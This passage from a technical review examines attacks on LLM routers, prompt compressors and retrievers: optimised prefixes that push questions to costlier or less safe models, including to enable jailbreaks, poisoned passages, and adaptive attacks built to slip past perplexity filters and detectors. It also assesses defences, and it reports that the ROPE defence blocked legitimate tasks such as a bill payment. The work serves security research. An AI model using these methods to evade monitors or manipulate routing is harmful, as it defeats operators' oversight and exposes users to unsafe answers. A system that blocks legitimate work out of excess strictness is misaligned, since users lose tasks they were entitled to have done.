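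Shafran and colleagues tried four instructions that told the router a question was complex, with erratic results. With the matrix-factorisation router, none of them upgraded any question from the weak model to the strong one, and on GSM8K all four sent every question meant for the strong model to the weak one. With the BERT classifier, the result depended on the wording. An instruction written by Google's Gemini upgraded at least 98% of questions on all three datasets, while one written by GPT-4o upgraded none on MMLU or GSM8K.

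*RerouteGuard* offers a partial explanation for why the meaningless strings work better. It compares the LLM scorer's internal representations of about 2,300 simple and complex questions, with and without attack prefixes. In a two-dimensional plot, the prompts with prefixes form a tight cluster closer to the ordinary complex questions than to the simple ones. The router apparently represents the strings much as it represents difficulty, though reducing thousands of dimensions to two can exaggerate the separation between groups.

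### Transfer between routers

An attacker who can't query the target's scoring function can prepare a gadget on another router. The table shows upgrade rates on MMLU for gadgets prepared on the router in each row and used against the router in each column. The diagonal repeats the results from direct attacks.

| Prepared on | Similarity | Matrix factorisation | BERT | LLM scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
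| Similarity | 90% | 66% | 44% | 81% |
| Matrix factorisation | 82% | 78% | 56% | 74% |
| BERT | 64% | 16% | 100% | 80% |
| LLM scorer | 53% | 20% | 46% | 95% |

Transferred gadgets average 57%, but individual results range from 16% to 82%. A gadget's success against its own router poorly predicts its success against others. The BERT gadgets worked perfectly on BERT but had the weakest result against matrix factorisation. Across all three datasets, transferred gadgets had an average upgrade rate of 70.2%. Five tokens were too few to change the score, while doubling the gadgets' length to 20 tokens raised the upgrade rate to 81.3%, and 50 tokens raised it to 84.2%.

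The type of question also matters. In *RerouteGuard*'s transfer test on GSM8K, the BERT classifier was the easiest target, and every transferred prefix had an upgrade rate above 86%. On MMLU, Shafran and colleagues' transferred gadgets upgraded only 44% to 56% of the BERT classifier's questions.

The attacker may also have to work around text that the developer adds to the prompt. When Shafran and colleagues put a formatting instruction between the gadget and the question, the average transfer rate fell from 57% to 49% on MMLU and from 73% to 64% on GSM8K. All four routers in these tests were trained on the same data, which favours the attacker, because a company's private router may differ more from any surrogate the attacker can obtain.

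### Commercial routers in late 2024

Shafran and colleagues then tried their 40 gadgets, ten from each open router, on commercial services whose parameters they didn't know. They used the 72 MT-Bench questions. Unify and NotDiamond chose between GPT-4o and the cheaper Mixtral 8x7B. OpenRouter chose among Llama-3-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

| Service | Sent to GPT-4o before | Upgrade rate | Cost of 72 questions |
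|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79% to 91% | $0.13 → about $0.22 |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15% to 21% | Not measured |
| OpenRouter | 4% | 100% for nine gadgets, 0% for the rest | $0.03 → $0.25 when the gadget worked |

Unify's costs rose by a factor of 1.7, the same as for the hypothetical developer who sends half of all questions to the strong model. OpenRouter's costs rose more than eightfold because it had been sending nearly everything to the cheapest model. Shafran and colleagues could not explain why each gadget moved either all of OpenRouter's questions or none. None of the ten gadgets prepared on the BERT classifier worked on OpenRouter.

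The attack on NotDiamond had almost no effect on the total number of questions sent to the stronger model, GPT-4o. Only about 13 of the 72 questions were going to Mixtral, so an upgrade rate of 15% to 21% moved just two or three questions to GPT-4o. Between 1% and 3% of the questions bound for GPT-4o went to Mixtral instead, which cancelled part of the gain. The attack also had little effect when OpenAI's o1-mini was the strong model and 46% of questions went to Mixtral. The gadgets upgraded 13% to 16% of those questions and downgraded 3% to 6% of the others.

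A fourth service, Martian, appeared to send every question to the same model whatever the customer's settings, so Shafran and colleagues left it out and notified the company. All of these results describe the services as they were when tested. The services have since changed the models they offer and may have changed their routers too.

### Learning a router from its choices

In *Route to Rome Attack*, Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026) revisited OpenRouter when its strong models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For their attack, R2A, they assume that the attacker can send questions to the router and see which model answers. Commercial routers often reveal the model's name so that customers can check their bills.

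The attacker sends the target 120 questions, which cost $0.98 on OpenRouter, and records its choices. These choices train a surrogate that combines up to five open routers with a small new one:

ŷ = softmax(α₀z₀ + α₁z₁ + … + α₅z₅).

Each z lists one router's scores for the target's candidate models, with z₀ coming from the new router. The weights α add up to 1, and the softmax function turns the combined scores into probabilities. If the target behaves like one of the open routers, training can give that router most of the weight; otherwise, the new router can partly compensate for the mismatch. When the target was one of the five, Tang and colleagues removed it from the surrogate.

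The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradients to find a suffix of up to 30 tokens. The search starts with one question and adds another each time the suffix works on all the questions so far. Because gradients from different routers differ greatly in size, R2A rescales them so that no single router dominates the search. Without this step, the share of questions that the matrix-factorisation router sent to the strong model fell from 95% to 49%, no better than with no suffix.

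R2A's attack success rate (ASR) counts every question that reaches a strong model, including those that would have gone there without the suffix. The table therefore adds a minimum upgrade rate, (ASR − rate without a suffix) / (1 − rate without a suffix). The true upgrade rate is higher if the suffix also caused downgrades. All figures are averages over six datasets.

| Target router | No suffix | Best other attack | R2A | Minimum upgrade rate |
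|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 40% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Matrix factorisation | 56% | 88% | 95% | 89% |
| Similarity ranking | 24% | 64% | 77% | 70% |
| LLM scorer | 62% | 80% | 81% | 50% |
| GraphRouter | 64% | 69% | 87% | 64% |
| RouterDC | 72% | 91% | 94% | 79% |
| P2L | 67% | 74% | 74% | 21% |
| OpenRouter | 27% | 44% | 74% | 64% |

R2A works on unfamiliar questions, since three of the six datasets were not used to prepare its suffix. Its lead over the other attacks is harder to interpret because R2A learned from 120 of the target router's choices, while the others used fixed wording or text prepared elsewhere. On P2L, which ranks models with a 7-billion-parameter language model, a plain request to reason step by step did as well as R2A.

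Asking more questions makes the attack much more successful against some targets. Against the BERT classifier, raising the budget from 80 questions to 120 raised the attack success rate from 58% to 87%. Going beyond 120 helped little on most routers. An attacker can easily afford 120 questions at these prices, though an operator could notice them if they all came from a new account.

OpenRouter's inconsistent routing makes its results uneven. Without a suffix, it sent an average of 37% of GSM8K questions to a strong model over three runs, with a standard deviation of 53 percentage points. Rates of 6%, 6% and 98% would produce those figures, so the router must have behaved very differently from one run to the next, which makes the rise to 88% under attack weak evidence. The evidence is firmer on MMLU, where the rate rose from 12% to 89%, and on RouterArena, a benchmark for testing routers,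 where it rose from 25% to 93%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 61%.

The suffix raised OpenRouter's price per million tokens by a factor of 2.7 on MMLU and 2.9 on RouterArena. The average RouterArena answer also grew from 356 tokens to 740, so if answers make up most of the bill, the cost per question rose about sixfold. On a set of short factual questions, answers became about half as long, which would offset part of the higher price.

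Tang and colleagues also tried suffixes prepared for OpenRouter on ChatGPT's automatic mode for GPT-5, which switched between a fast setting and a reasoning setting. ChatGPT didn't reveal which setting it had used, so they inferred it from the answers to 50 questions. A classifier trained to recognise the reasoning setting's style scored that setting's answers 0.87 on average and the fast setting's answers 0.23. In automatic mode, the average was 0.41 without a suffix and 0.69 with one. If the suffix affected only the routing, the share of questions reaching the reasoning setting would have risen from 28% to 72%.

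But the suffix may also have changed the style of the answers directly. A control test with the suffix in the fast setting would show how much. A language model judge preferred the answers to the attacked questions overall in 64% of 50 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% or 7% of the time. The result suggests that GPT-5's router was vulnerable but doesn't establish how often the attack worked.

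### When rerouting makes answers worse

Sending more questions to the strong model usually gives users answers that are better or about as good, at the operator's expense. In Shafran and colleagues' tests with GPT-4 as the strong model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62–68% to 85–90%.

An attacker can instead lower the score, so that hard questions go to the weak model and the user gets worse answers. *RerouteGuard* calls this quality hijacking and tests it with GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B. On the sample of 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4o alone scored 58% and Mixtral alone scored 14%. Each router normally sent half the problems to each model. The table shows the effect of prefixes found with Shafran and colleagues' search.

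| Router | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Sent to Mixtral after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 38% | 15.1% | 97.4% |
| BERT classifier | 34% | 18.1% | 86.9% |
| Similarity ranking | 38% | 21.5% | 85.4% |
| LLM scorer | 33% | 33.8% | 50.9% |

The change of model explains nearly all of the drop in accuracy. If Mixtral answers 97.4% of the problems and GPT-4o the rest, the expected accuracy is 0.974 × 14% + 0.026 × 58% = 15.1%, the same as the measured figure for matrix factorisation. The prefixes themselves evidently did not make the models less accurate.

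Even before the attack, the routers did about as well on GSM8K as random assignment. Splitting the problems between the two models by coin toss would give an expected accuracy of 36%, and the four routers' accuracy in the "before" column ranged from 33% to 38%. A perfect router could have reached at least 58% while sending only half of the problems to GPT-4o. The routers' scores therefore had little to do with which problems needed the stronger model. Shafran and colleagues' results for the same dataset show a similar pattern.

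Lowering a score is generally harder than raising it. The LLM scorer's scores were the hardest to lower, and on MMLU and MT-Bench, prefixes designed to send questions to Mixtral sent more of them to GPT-4o. When Shafran and colleagues tried to lower the LLM scorer's scores, they downgraded at most 5% of the questions bound for the strong model and upgraded 21% to 55% of the others. *RerouteGuard* suggests that rare words and odd strings make a prompt look more complex whatever the attacker intends. Prefixes in ordinary language partly avoided this problem, and with the LLM scorer they moved 29.8% of the GSM8K problems bound for GPT-4o to Mixtral.

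It is less clear who could carry out such an attack. *RerouteGuard* assumes an attacker who intercepts another person's question and adds a prefix before it reaches the router. This attacker could also rewrite the question itself, though rerouting it might attract less attention. A supplier could attack the purchasing assistant more easily if the router scored the prompt after retrieval, because the prompt would then include the supplier's own product description. None of the three attack studies placed the attack text in a retrieved document.

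### Routing to a less safe model

Some models refuse harmful requests less reliably than others, and the cheaper model in a pair may have weaker safeguards. Users therefore have a reason to steer a request to the weak model if the strong one would refuse it. *RerouteGuard* found that the matrix-factorisation router was by far the easiest to manipulate in this way, and that the system then produced substantially more harmful answers. The LLM scorer again resisted prefixes of meaningless tokens.

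Rerouting doesn't weaken either model's safety training, so an attacker gains little if both have similar safeguards. In these tests, Mixtral complied with most of the harmful requests when used alone, while GPT-4o refused most of them. Mixtral, the weak model, also received half of the harmful requests without any attack, because the developer's threshold was based on difficulty, not danger. An unsafe model in the pool therefore exposes the system even if nobody manipulates the router.

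In *PROMISQROUTE*, published on 19 August 2025, the security vendor Adversa AI claimed that a short phrase in a ChatGPT request could make GPT-5's router choose a smaller model that was easier to jailbreak. In its main example, a jailbreak failed in the default mode, succeeded when the testers put the phrase first, and failed again when they selected the reasoning model by hand.

The company gives individual examples but no success rate. It inferred the switch largely from how fast the reply came, and in one test it acknowledges that it could not be sure which model answered. A chat model can also refuse a request once and accept it on another attempt, and the added phrase may have influenced the answering model directly. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to repeat each request many times, both in automatic mode and with each model fixed.

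SecurityWeek reported the claim and described the routing process as opaque. *RerouteGuard* cites the claim as a practical case, but its own attack tests cover only the four open routers. Tang and colleagues tested only whether GPT-5's automatic mode could be pushed towards more reasoning, the opposite of the alleged downgrade. There is no known reply from OpenAI or independent measurement of the downgrade.

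## Which defences hold, and at what cost

Developers add routers and compressors to save money, so a defence that costs as much as the component saves leaves no reason to use the component. This rules out several defences that might otherwise work.

### What a defence can afford to cost

If an application pays 5 cents for an answer from the strong model and half a cent for one from the weak model, and sends a fifth of its questions to the strong one, a thousand questions cost $14 with the router and $50 without it. Routing therefore saves 3.6 cents per question. Checking every question at 5 cents each, the price of a strong-model answer, would raise the bill to $64, so the developer would do better to drop the router and use the strong model for everything.

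The practical limit is lower, because a defence is worth only the loss it prevents. Suppose a share a of questions carries an attack with upgrade rate u, the router normally sends a share s to the strong model, and the two models cost c_s and c_w per answer. The average loss per question is

a × u × (1 − s) × (c_s − c_w).

If a tenth of questions carry an attack with a 90% upgrade rate, the average loss per question is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 4.5 = 0.32 cents. A check that makes one extra call to the weak model costs half a cent per question, which is more than the loss. If every question carries the attack, the loss rises to 3.2 cents and the check pays for itself. Some operators may want the check even when it costs more than the loss, since attackers may attack more often if nothing stops them.

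At real prices, a defence may have to cost even less. When Shafran and colleagues attacked Unify, the cost of 72 questions rose from $0.13 to about $0.22, an increase of about an eighth of a cent per question. To save money, a defence for that service would have to cost less than this increase, even if every customer were attacking it.

Inspecting a compressor's input can also cost more than the compressor saves. The purchasing assistant's compressor removes 3,000 of 6,000 tokens of supplier text, so a language model that inspected all 6,000 first would read twice as many tokens as the compressor removes. If that model cost more than half as much per token as the backend model, the developer would save money by removing both the inspector and the compressor.

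### Filters that look for odd text

A perplexity filter flags text that a small language model predicts poorly. Shafran and colleagues used GPT-2, which needs little compute, and set the threshold using ordinary questions. An operator can reject flagged questions or send them to the weak model.

With a threshold of 55, the filter caught 97% of GSM8K questions that carried a gadget made for the similarity router and flagged 3% of normal ones. Even a 3% false positive rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 questions carry a gadget, the filter catches nearly all of them but also flags about 30 normal questions, so about three out of four flags are wrong.

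That test used gadgets made without regard to the filter. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it must pass. Shafran and colleagues built one by making the gadget search maximise

S(c + x) − α × |PPL(c) − ρ|,

where S(c + x) is the router's score for gadget c followed by question x, PPL(c) is the gadget's perplexity, ρ is the average perplexity of 100 ordinary questions, and α is 0.01. Suppose ρ is 40. A gadget with a score of 0.60 and a perplexity of 300 gets 0.60 − 2.60 = −2.00. One with a score of 0.45 and a perplexity of 45 gets 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, so the search prefers it. Simply minimising perplexity can overshoot, because text far more predictable than ordinary questions also stands out.

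At the same threshold of 55, the filter caught none of the questions carrying an adapted gadget for the similarity router. Moving the threshold would not have helped much. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures a filter across all thresholds, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked question has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect filter scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. On GSM8K, the average AUC was between 0.66 and 0.71, depending on the router. On MMLU and MT-Bench it was between 0.50 and 0.55, even though the attack had taken its target perplexity from GSM8K questions.

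The filter weakened the attack somewhat, lowering the average upgrade rate across the four routers and three datasets from 94% to 81%. The largest drops were on MMLU, where the rate fell from 90% to 59% for the similarity router and from 100% to 66% for the BERT classifier.

A perplexity filter can also fail without an adaptive attack. To avoid false alarms, *RerouteGuard* set its threshold at 223.59, the highest perplexity among its normal questions. But attacked GSM8K questions had an average perplexity of 113, so the filter caught about 5% of them. A developer whose customers ask many kinds of questions must likewise either flag the strangest normal questions or let through attacks on plainer ones.

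### Why the same filters miss edits to compressed text

Attacks on compressors change a few words in a long text, which barely affects its perplexity. Suppose a 400-token product description averages 4 bits per token (a perplexity of 16), and an attacker raises ten tokens from 4 bits to 12. The average rises to 4.2 bits and the perplexity to 18.4. By contrast, a gadget of ten tokens at 14 bits each, placed before a 60-token question that also averages 4 bits per token, raises the perplexity from 16 to 43.

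Liu and colleagues edited text bound for LLMLingua and for ICAE, a soft compressor, and tested whether perplexity filters could detect the edits. One filter measured perplexity over the whole text, and another measured it in short windows, which should make local oddities easier to find. They also asked GPT-5 to judge whether the text was natural and coherent, without showing it the original. The table gives the range of detection rates across the kinds of edit.

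| Detector | Promotion | Degradation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, whole text | 3.5–13% | 0–9% | 1.8–2.5% |
| Perplexity, windows | 6–17% | 0–9% | 2.5–3.6% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 5–17% | 1.5–9% | 3.6–8.2% |

Neither perplexity filter caught any of HardCom's degradation edits. That fits the attack's design, since the edits are meant to make the chosen words more predictable, which makes the text look more ordinary.

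The table has no false-alarm rates, so even its highest figures may overstate what the detectors can do. A filter that flags 13% of edited descriptions does no better than chance if it also flags 13% of clean ones. None of the detectors was tested against an adaptive attack, though attackers would have little need to adapt when detection rates are this low.

### A detector that compares questions in pairs

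Shafran and colleagues discuss two stronger defences for routers, both of which run a language model on every question. The model could judge whether the question looks natural, or paraphrase it to remove any meaningless strings. They consider both defences impractical because of the cost, and did not measure either. They add that paraphrasing may make answers worse, and that an attacker can optimise gadgets to look natural to a language model.

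*RerouteGuard* proposes a detector that needs less compute, built on XLM-RoBERTa, a small text encoder. Its training data combine 11,557 simple questions with copies that carry attack prefixes. The detector learns to predict whether two questions belong to the same class (both normal or both attacked). It pairs each new question with four known normal ones and blocks the question if it predicts different classes for at least three of the pairs.

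Comparing each question with known normal ones helps the defence avoid false alarms. A version trained to classify questions one at a time did well on open-ended questions like those in its training data, but flagged more than 85% of normal questions in MMLU and GSM8K. It had apparently learned to classify unfamiliar kinds of question as attacks.

The table compares defences on held-out simple questions. The two middle columns give attack success rates against the BERT router. The last column gives average accuracy on equal numbers of attacked and normal questions, so flagging every question would score 50%.

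| Defence | Meaningless prefixes | Plain-language prefixes | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | – |
| Perplexity filter | 34% | 100% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard | 2% | 0% | 48% |
| Llama Guard | 48% | 47% | 51% |
| Majority vote of four routers | 99% | 100% | – |
| Pairwise detector | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for injections and jailbreaks, stops these attacks only because it flags nearly every question, including normal ones. Llama Guard, which screens for unsafe content, does about as well as guessing, since a rerouted mathematics question contains nothing unsafe. Voting among several routers fails because a prefix that works against one of them usually works against the others too.

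The pairwise detector takes 0.009 seconds per question, compared with 0.04 seconds for the fastest of the four routers. Its false alarms are a bigger problem than the delay. *RerouteGuard* gives the average false-positive rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. In a separate test on 11,421 hard questions, the kind the operator pays to have the strong model answer, the detector's accuracy was 96%. If none of those questions were attacks, it would have blocked about 4% of them.

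This detector was tested against two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker could see the router's and the detector's scores, and searched for prefixes that raised the difference between the router's score and half the detector's estimated probability of an attack. This never succeeded against any of the four routers. In the second, the attacker could also calculate gradients through the detector, and succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% with no defence.

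The second result shows that some prefixes mislead both the router and the detector, so the score-based search in the first probably failed because it was too weak to find them. That search used one fixed balance between the two goals, and a more patient attacker could try others. Keeping the detector's parameters secret might not be enough to prevent this, because an attacker might copy the detector by watching which questions it blocks. Tang and colleagues trained a useful copy of a router in a similar way, from 120 of its choices.

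### A spending limit for each customer

An operator can also limit the bill without detecting attacks. Shafran and colleagues suggest a separate routing threshold for each customer, adjusted over time so that a steady share of that customer's questions reaches the strong model. If the share is a fifth, a customer who adds a gadget to every question gains nothing, because the threshold rises until only a fifth of the questions reach it.

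They describe this as a possibility but do not test it. The router would make poor decisions about new customers until it had seen enough of their questions, and it would penalise customers whose questions really were hard. An attacker could open many accounts, even one per question. A customer could also put the gadget only on the questions that matter most to them. The operator's costs would stay within the limit, but the customer would decide which questions got the better model.

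### Hardening the retriever

Defences for retrievers have to stop a poisoned passage from outranking genuine ones. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) proposes two methods that change how the application uses the retriever's embeddings without changing the retriever's parameters.

RAGPart cuts every document into N fragments and embeds each one. For every combination of k fragments, it averages the embeddings and runs a separate search. The application keeps the documents that appear most often across the result lists. The method relies on fragments of an ordinary document usually having embeddings similar to the whole document's. Some retrievers, including Contriever, learn this similarity directly because their training treats a random part of a document as a match for the whole.

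When scores are dot products, the score of an average embedding equals the average of its fragments' scores. Suppose N is 3 and k is 2, so each combination averages two of a passage's three fragments. If each fragment of a genuine passage scores 8, all its combinations also score 8. An attacker's passage has one fragment with an optimised trigger that scores 13 and two irrelevant fragments that score 1 each. Its three combinations score 7, 7 and 1, so the genuine passage ranks higher in every list.

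The attacker could respond by strengthening the trigger. Raising it to 17 gives the combinations scores of 9, 9 and 1, so the poisoned passage wins two of the three lists. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that this would take unusually long embeddings, which are hard to produce and easy to detect. It is doubtful that they are hard to produce for Contriever, since Li and colleagues produced adversarial passages with embeddings about five times the normal length. A filter on embedding length should still catch them.

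RAGMask retrieves more documents than the application needs, then hides a few tokens at a time in each one and recalculates the document's similarity to the question. If hiding a segment lowers the similarity by at least a set amount δ, RAGMask removes that segment. It then ranks the documents again. Suppose δ is 1 and a poisoned passage scores 9, but only 4 when its trigger is hidden. RAGMask removes the trigger, and the passage drops down the ranking. But a long genuine document's score may also depend on the one sentence that answers the question, and RAGMask could remove that sentence too.

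Both methods need more computation than a normal search. If N is 5 and k is 3, there are ten combinations, so the purchasing assistant would store 500,000 embeddings instead of 50,000 and run ten searches per question. With RAGMask, checking 40 descriptions of 300 tokens in 10-token segments means running the retriever's encoder 1,200 extra times per question. Retrievers are much smaller than backend models and can process many segments at once, so the delay may be acceptable.

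Pathmanathan and colleagues tested the defences with four retrievers on Natural Questions and on a collection of 57,638 financial documents. Two of the four attacks used HotFlip, one with the trigger in a single place and the other with it spread across the document. A third copied the question into the document. The fourth, AdvRAGgen, used a language model trained to paraphrase a harmful document so that the retriever returns it. The paper reports that both defences consistently lowered the attacks' success while keeping retrieval useful when there was no attack. A perplexity filter could detect the HotFlip passages but not the copied questions or the paraphrases.

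These tests count an attack as successful when the retriever returns a poisoned document, so they do not measure how often the backend model's answer changed. AdvRAGgen is also not fully adaptive. Its training rewards text that keeps the document's meaning, resembles the question in the retriever's embedding space and avoids copying the question's words, but does not reward text for surviving RAGPart or RAGMask. Nie and colleagues' CRCP attack would be a harder test of RAGPart, because it is designed to make every chunk of a document likely to be retrieved.

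### Retraining the component

Adversarial training trains the retriever's encoder to give poisoned passages low scores. The developer generates these passages and adds them to the training data as wrong matches. After each round of training, the application has to compute new embeddings for its whole collection.

A fair test would use new attack passages made for the retrained model. HotFlip passages made for one retriever seldom work on another, so passages made before the retraining might fail just because the parameters have changed. RAGPart and RAGMask don't involve retraining, so they provide no evidence on this question.

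For compressors, the nearest equivalent is *SecurityLingua*, but it trains a compressor to expose jailbreaks, not to resist edits such as HardCom's.

Training against that kind of edit would need a different goal, such as penalising the compressor when it keeps different facts from the original text and an edited version. This proposal has no test results, and it too might not work against attacks that differ from those used in training.

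### Training the backend model

Two established defences train the backend model to resist prompt injection. StruQ separates the developer's prompt and outside data into two channels, so the model can learn to take instructions only from the prompt. SecAlign fine-tunes the model on pairs of better and worse responses, a method called preference optimisation.

Liu and colleagues used both defences as backend models behind a compressor and report "detection" rates of 1.5% to 10%. Neither defence is a detector, so these rates are presumably the share of attacks that failed. They probably cover only edits that had already worked on another model. If they covered every attempt, a rate of 7.5% for StruQ on token-level promotion would mean that 92.5% succeeded, far above the 63% to 65% in the main experiments.

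Both defences teach a model to ignore commands in untrusted text, but these edits contain no commands. Such training could still help against attacks on retrievers, where the poisoned passage often contains an instruction.

### Keeping rules away from the compressor

A developer can limit the damage from a successful attack by restricting what the component can change. One option is to compress trusted and untrusted text separately, so that a supplier's wording can't make the compressor drop the rule that orders above $1,000 need approval. LLMLingua partly does this by setting separate compression rates for instructions and demonstrations.

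Exempting safety rules from compression is simpler. In the purchasing assistant, keeping all 400 tokens of the system prompt instead of 340 makes the compressed prompt about 2% longer. But if an agent's system prompt also lists 100 tools at 200 tokens each, exempting the whole prompt would leave those 20,000 tokens uncompressed too, most of them written by outside publishers. The developer therefore has to mark only the rules as exempt.

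Neither option protects one supplier's facts from another's edits, because all the supplier descriptions still share a budget. If the developer gave each of the 20 descriptions its own 150 tokens, a supplier could no longer crowd out its rivals, but it could still promote its own product or edit a rival's page where the platform allows it.

The evidence for separate budgets and exemptions for safety rules is indirect. In Ying and colleagues' tests, agents never broke a restriction that remained in their history. Hou and Yang's agents did far better when the compressor kept whole sections of instructions than when LLMLingua deleted tokens. These results show that keeping the rules helps, but neither experiment included an attack on the compressor, so the designs remain proposals as defences against an attacker.

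### Letting a component only tighten a policy

A third option is to give a component a strict default policy that it can tighten but never loosen. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) test this in *ROPE*, a defence against prompt injection. Its router is a language model that decides, for each task, which sources the agent may trust for the details of an action. It doesn't choose which model answers.

Before deployment, the developer lists every tool that can change something, such as one that sends money, and marks the inputs that could cause harm, such as the recipient's account. Each of these inputs gets a default rule about where its value may come from. When a task arrives, the router reads the user's request, facts about the user's account and the default rules, and can replace any default that doesn't fit the task. While the agent works, fixed code records the source of everything the agent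 reads and blocks any action that uses a value from a source the rules don't allow.

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing assistant to pay an invoice using the account number in the company's protected supplier records. The default rule might accept only an account number that the employee typed. The router can loosen this rule to accept numbers from those records too. If a supplier's web page gives a different number, the code blocks payment to that account, however persuasive the page is.

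The router never reads the web page, so an outsider's text can't influence its decision. But the router can still make mistakes, and weaker models make more. Over 60 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 loosened 2 default rules, while Gemini-3-Flash loosened 67. Ma and colleagues therefore added a clamp, which discards any change that would loosen a default. They tested it on AgentDyn, a set of agent tasks with injected instructions, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

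| Policy | Attack success | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.6% | 46.7% |
| Default rules, no router | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as router | 0.3% | 36.7% |
| Three cheaper routers | 1.6–5.8% | 20.0–23.3% |
| Three cheaper routers, with clamp | 0.0% | 15.0–18.3% |

With the clamp, no attack succeeded, but there was also no reason to use a cheaper router. Agents completed 9 to 11 of the 60 tasks with the clamp, compared with 15 when they followed the default rules without a router. The router was worth using only when it was Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model than the agent it protected, which makes cost a problem again. ROPE calls the router once per task, so the cost matters less for an agent that takes many steps than for an application that answers one short question.

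The clamp test used a fixed attack. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues used an adaptive attack that rewrote each injected instruction over six rounds against the running defence. The attack had a negligible effect on ROPE when Claude Opus 4.8 was the router. It raised the attack success rate from 7.1% to 28.5% with one of the agent models against DRIFT, a defence that uses a language model to judge the agent's actions as it works.

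ROPE's strictness also blocks legitimate work. In one task, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, but the payee's account number appeared only on the bill. ROPE refused the payment because an attacker could have written that text. In the tests without an attack, 215 of 411 tasks failed, and ROPE had blocked an action in 96 of those. ROPE blocked nothing in the other 119, most of which also failed with no defence.

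The same principle could apply to components that shorten or route prompts. Designers could let a compressor delete supplier text but never a rule, and let a model router move a sensitive request only to a model with equal or stronger safeguards. Ma and colleagues did not test either. Their clamp corrects the mistakes of a component that outsiders can't reach, whereas a compressor has to read outsiders' text.

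ROPE also checks only the actions an agent takes through its tools. Of the 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against it across all the benchmarks and agent models, 23 made the agent recommend a particular hotel in its reply. ROPE would likewise have no action to block if a supplier attacked the compressor to get its laptop recommended.
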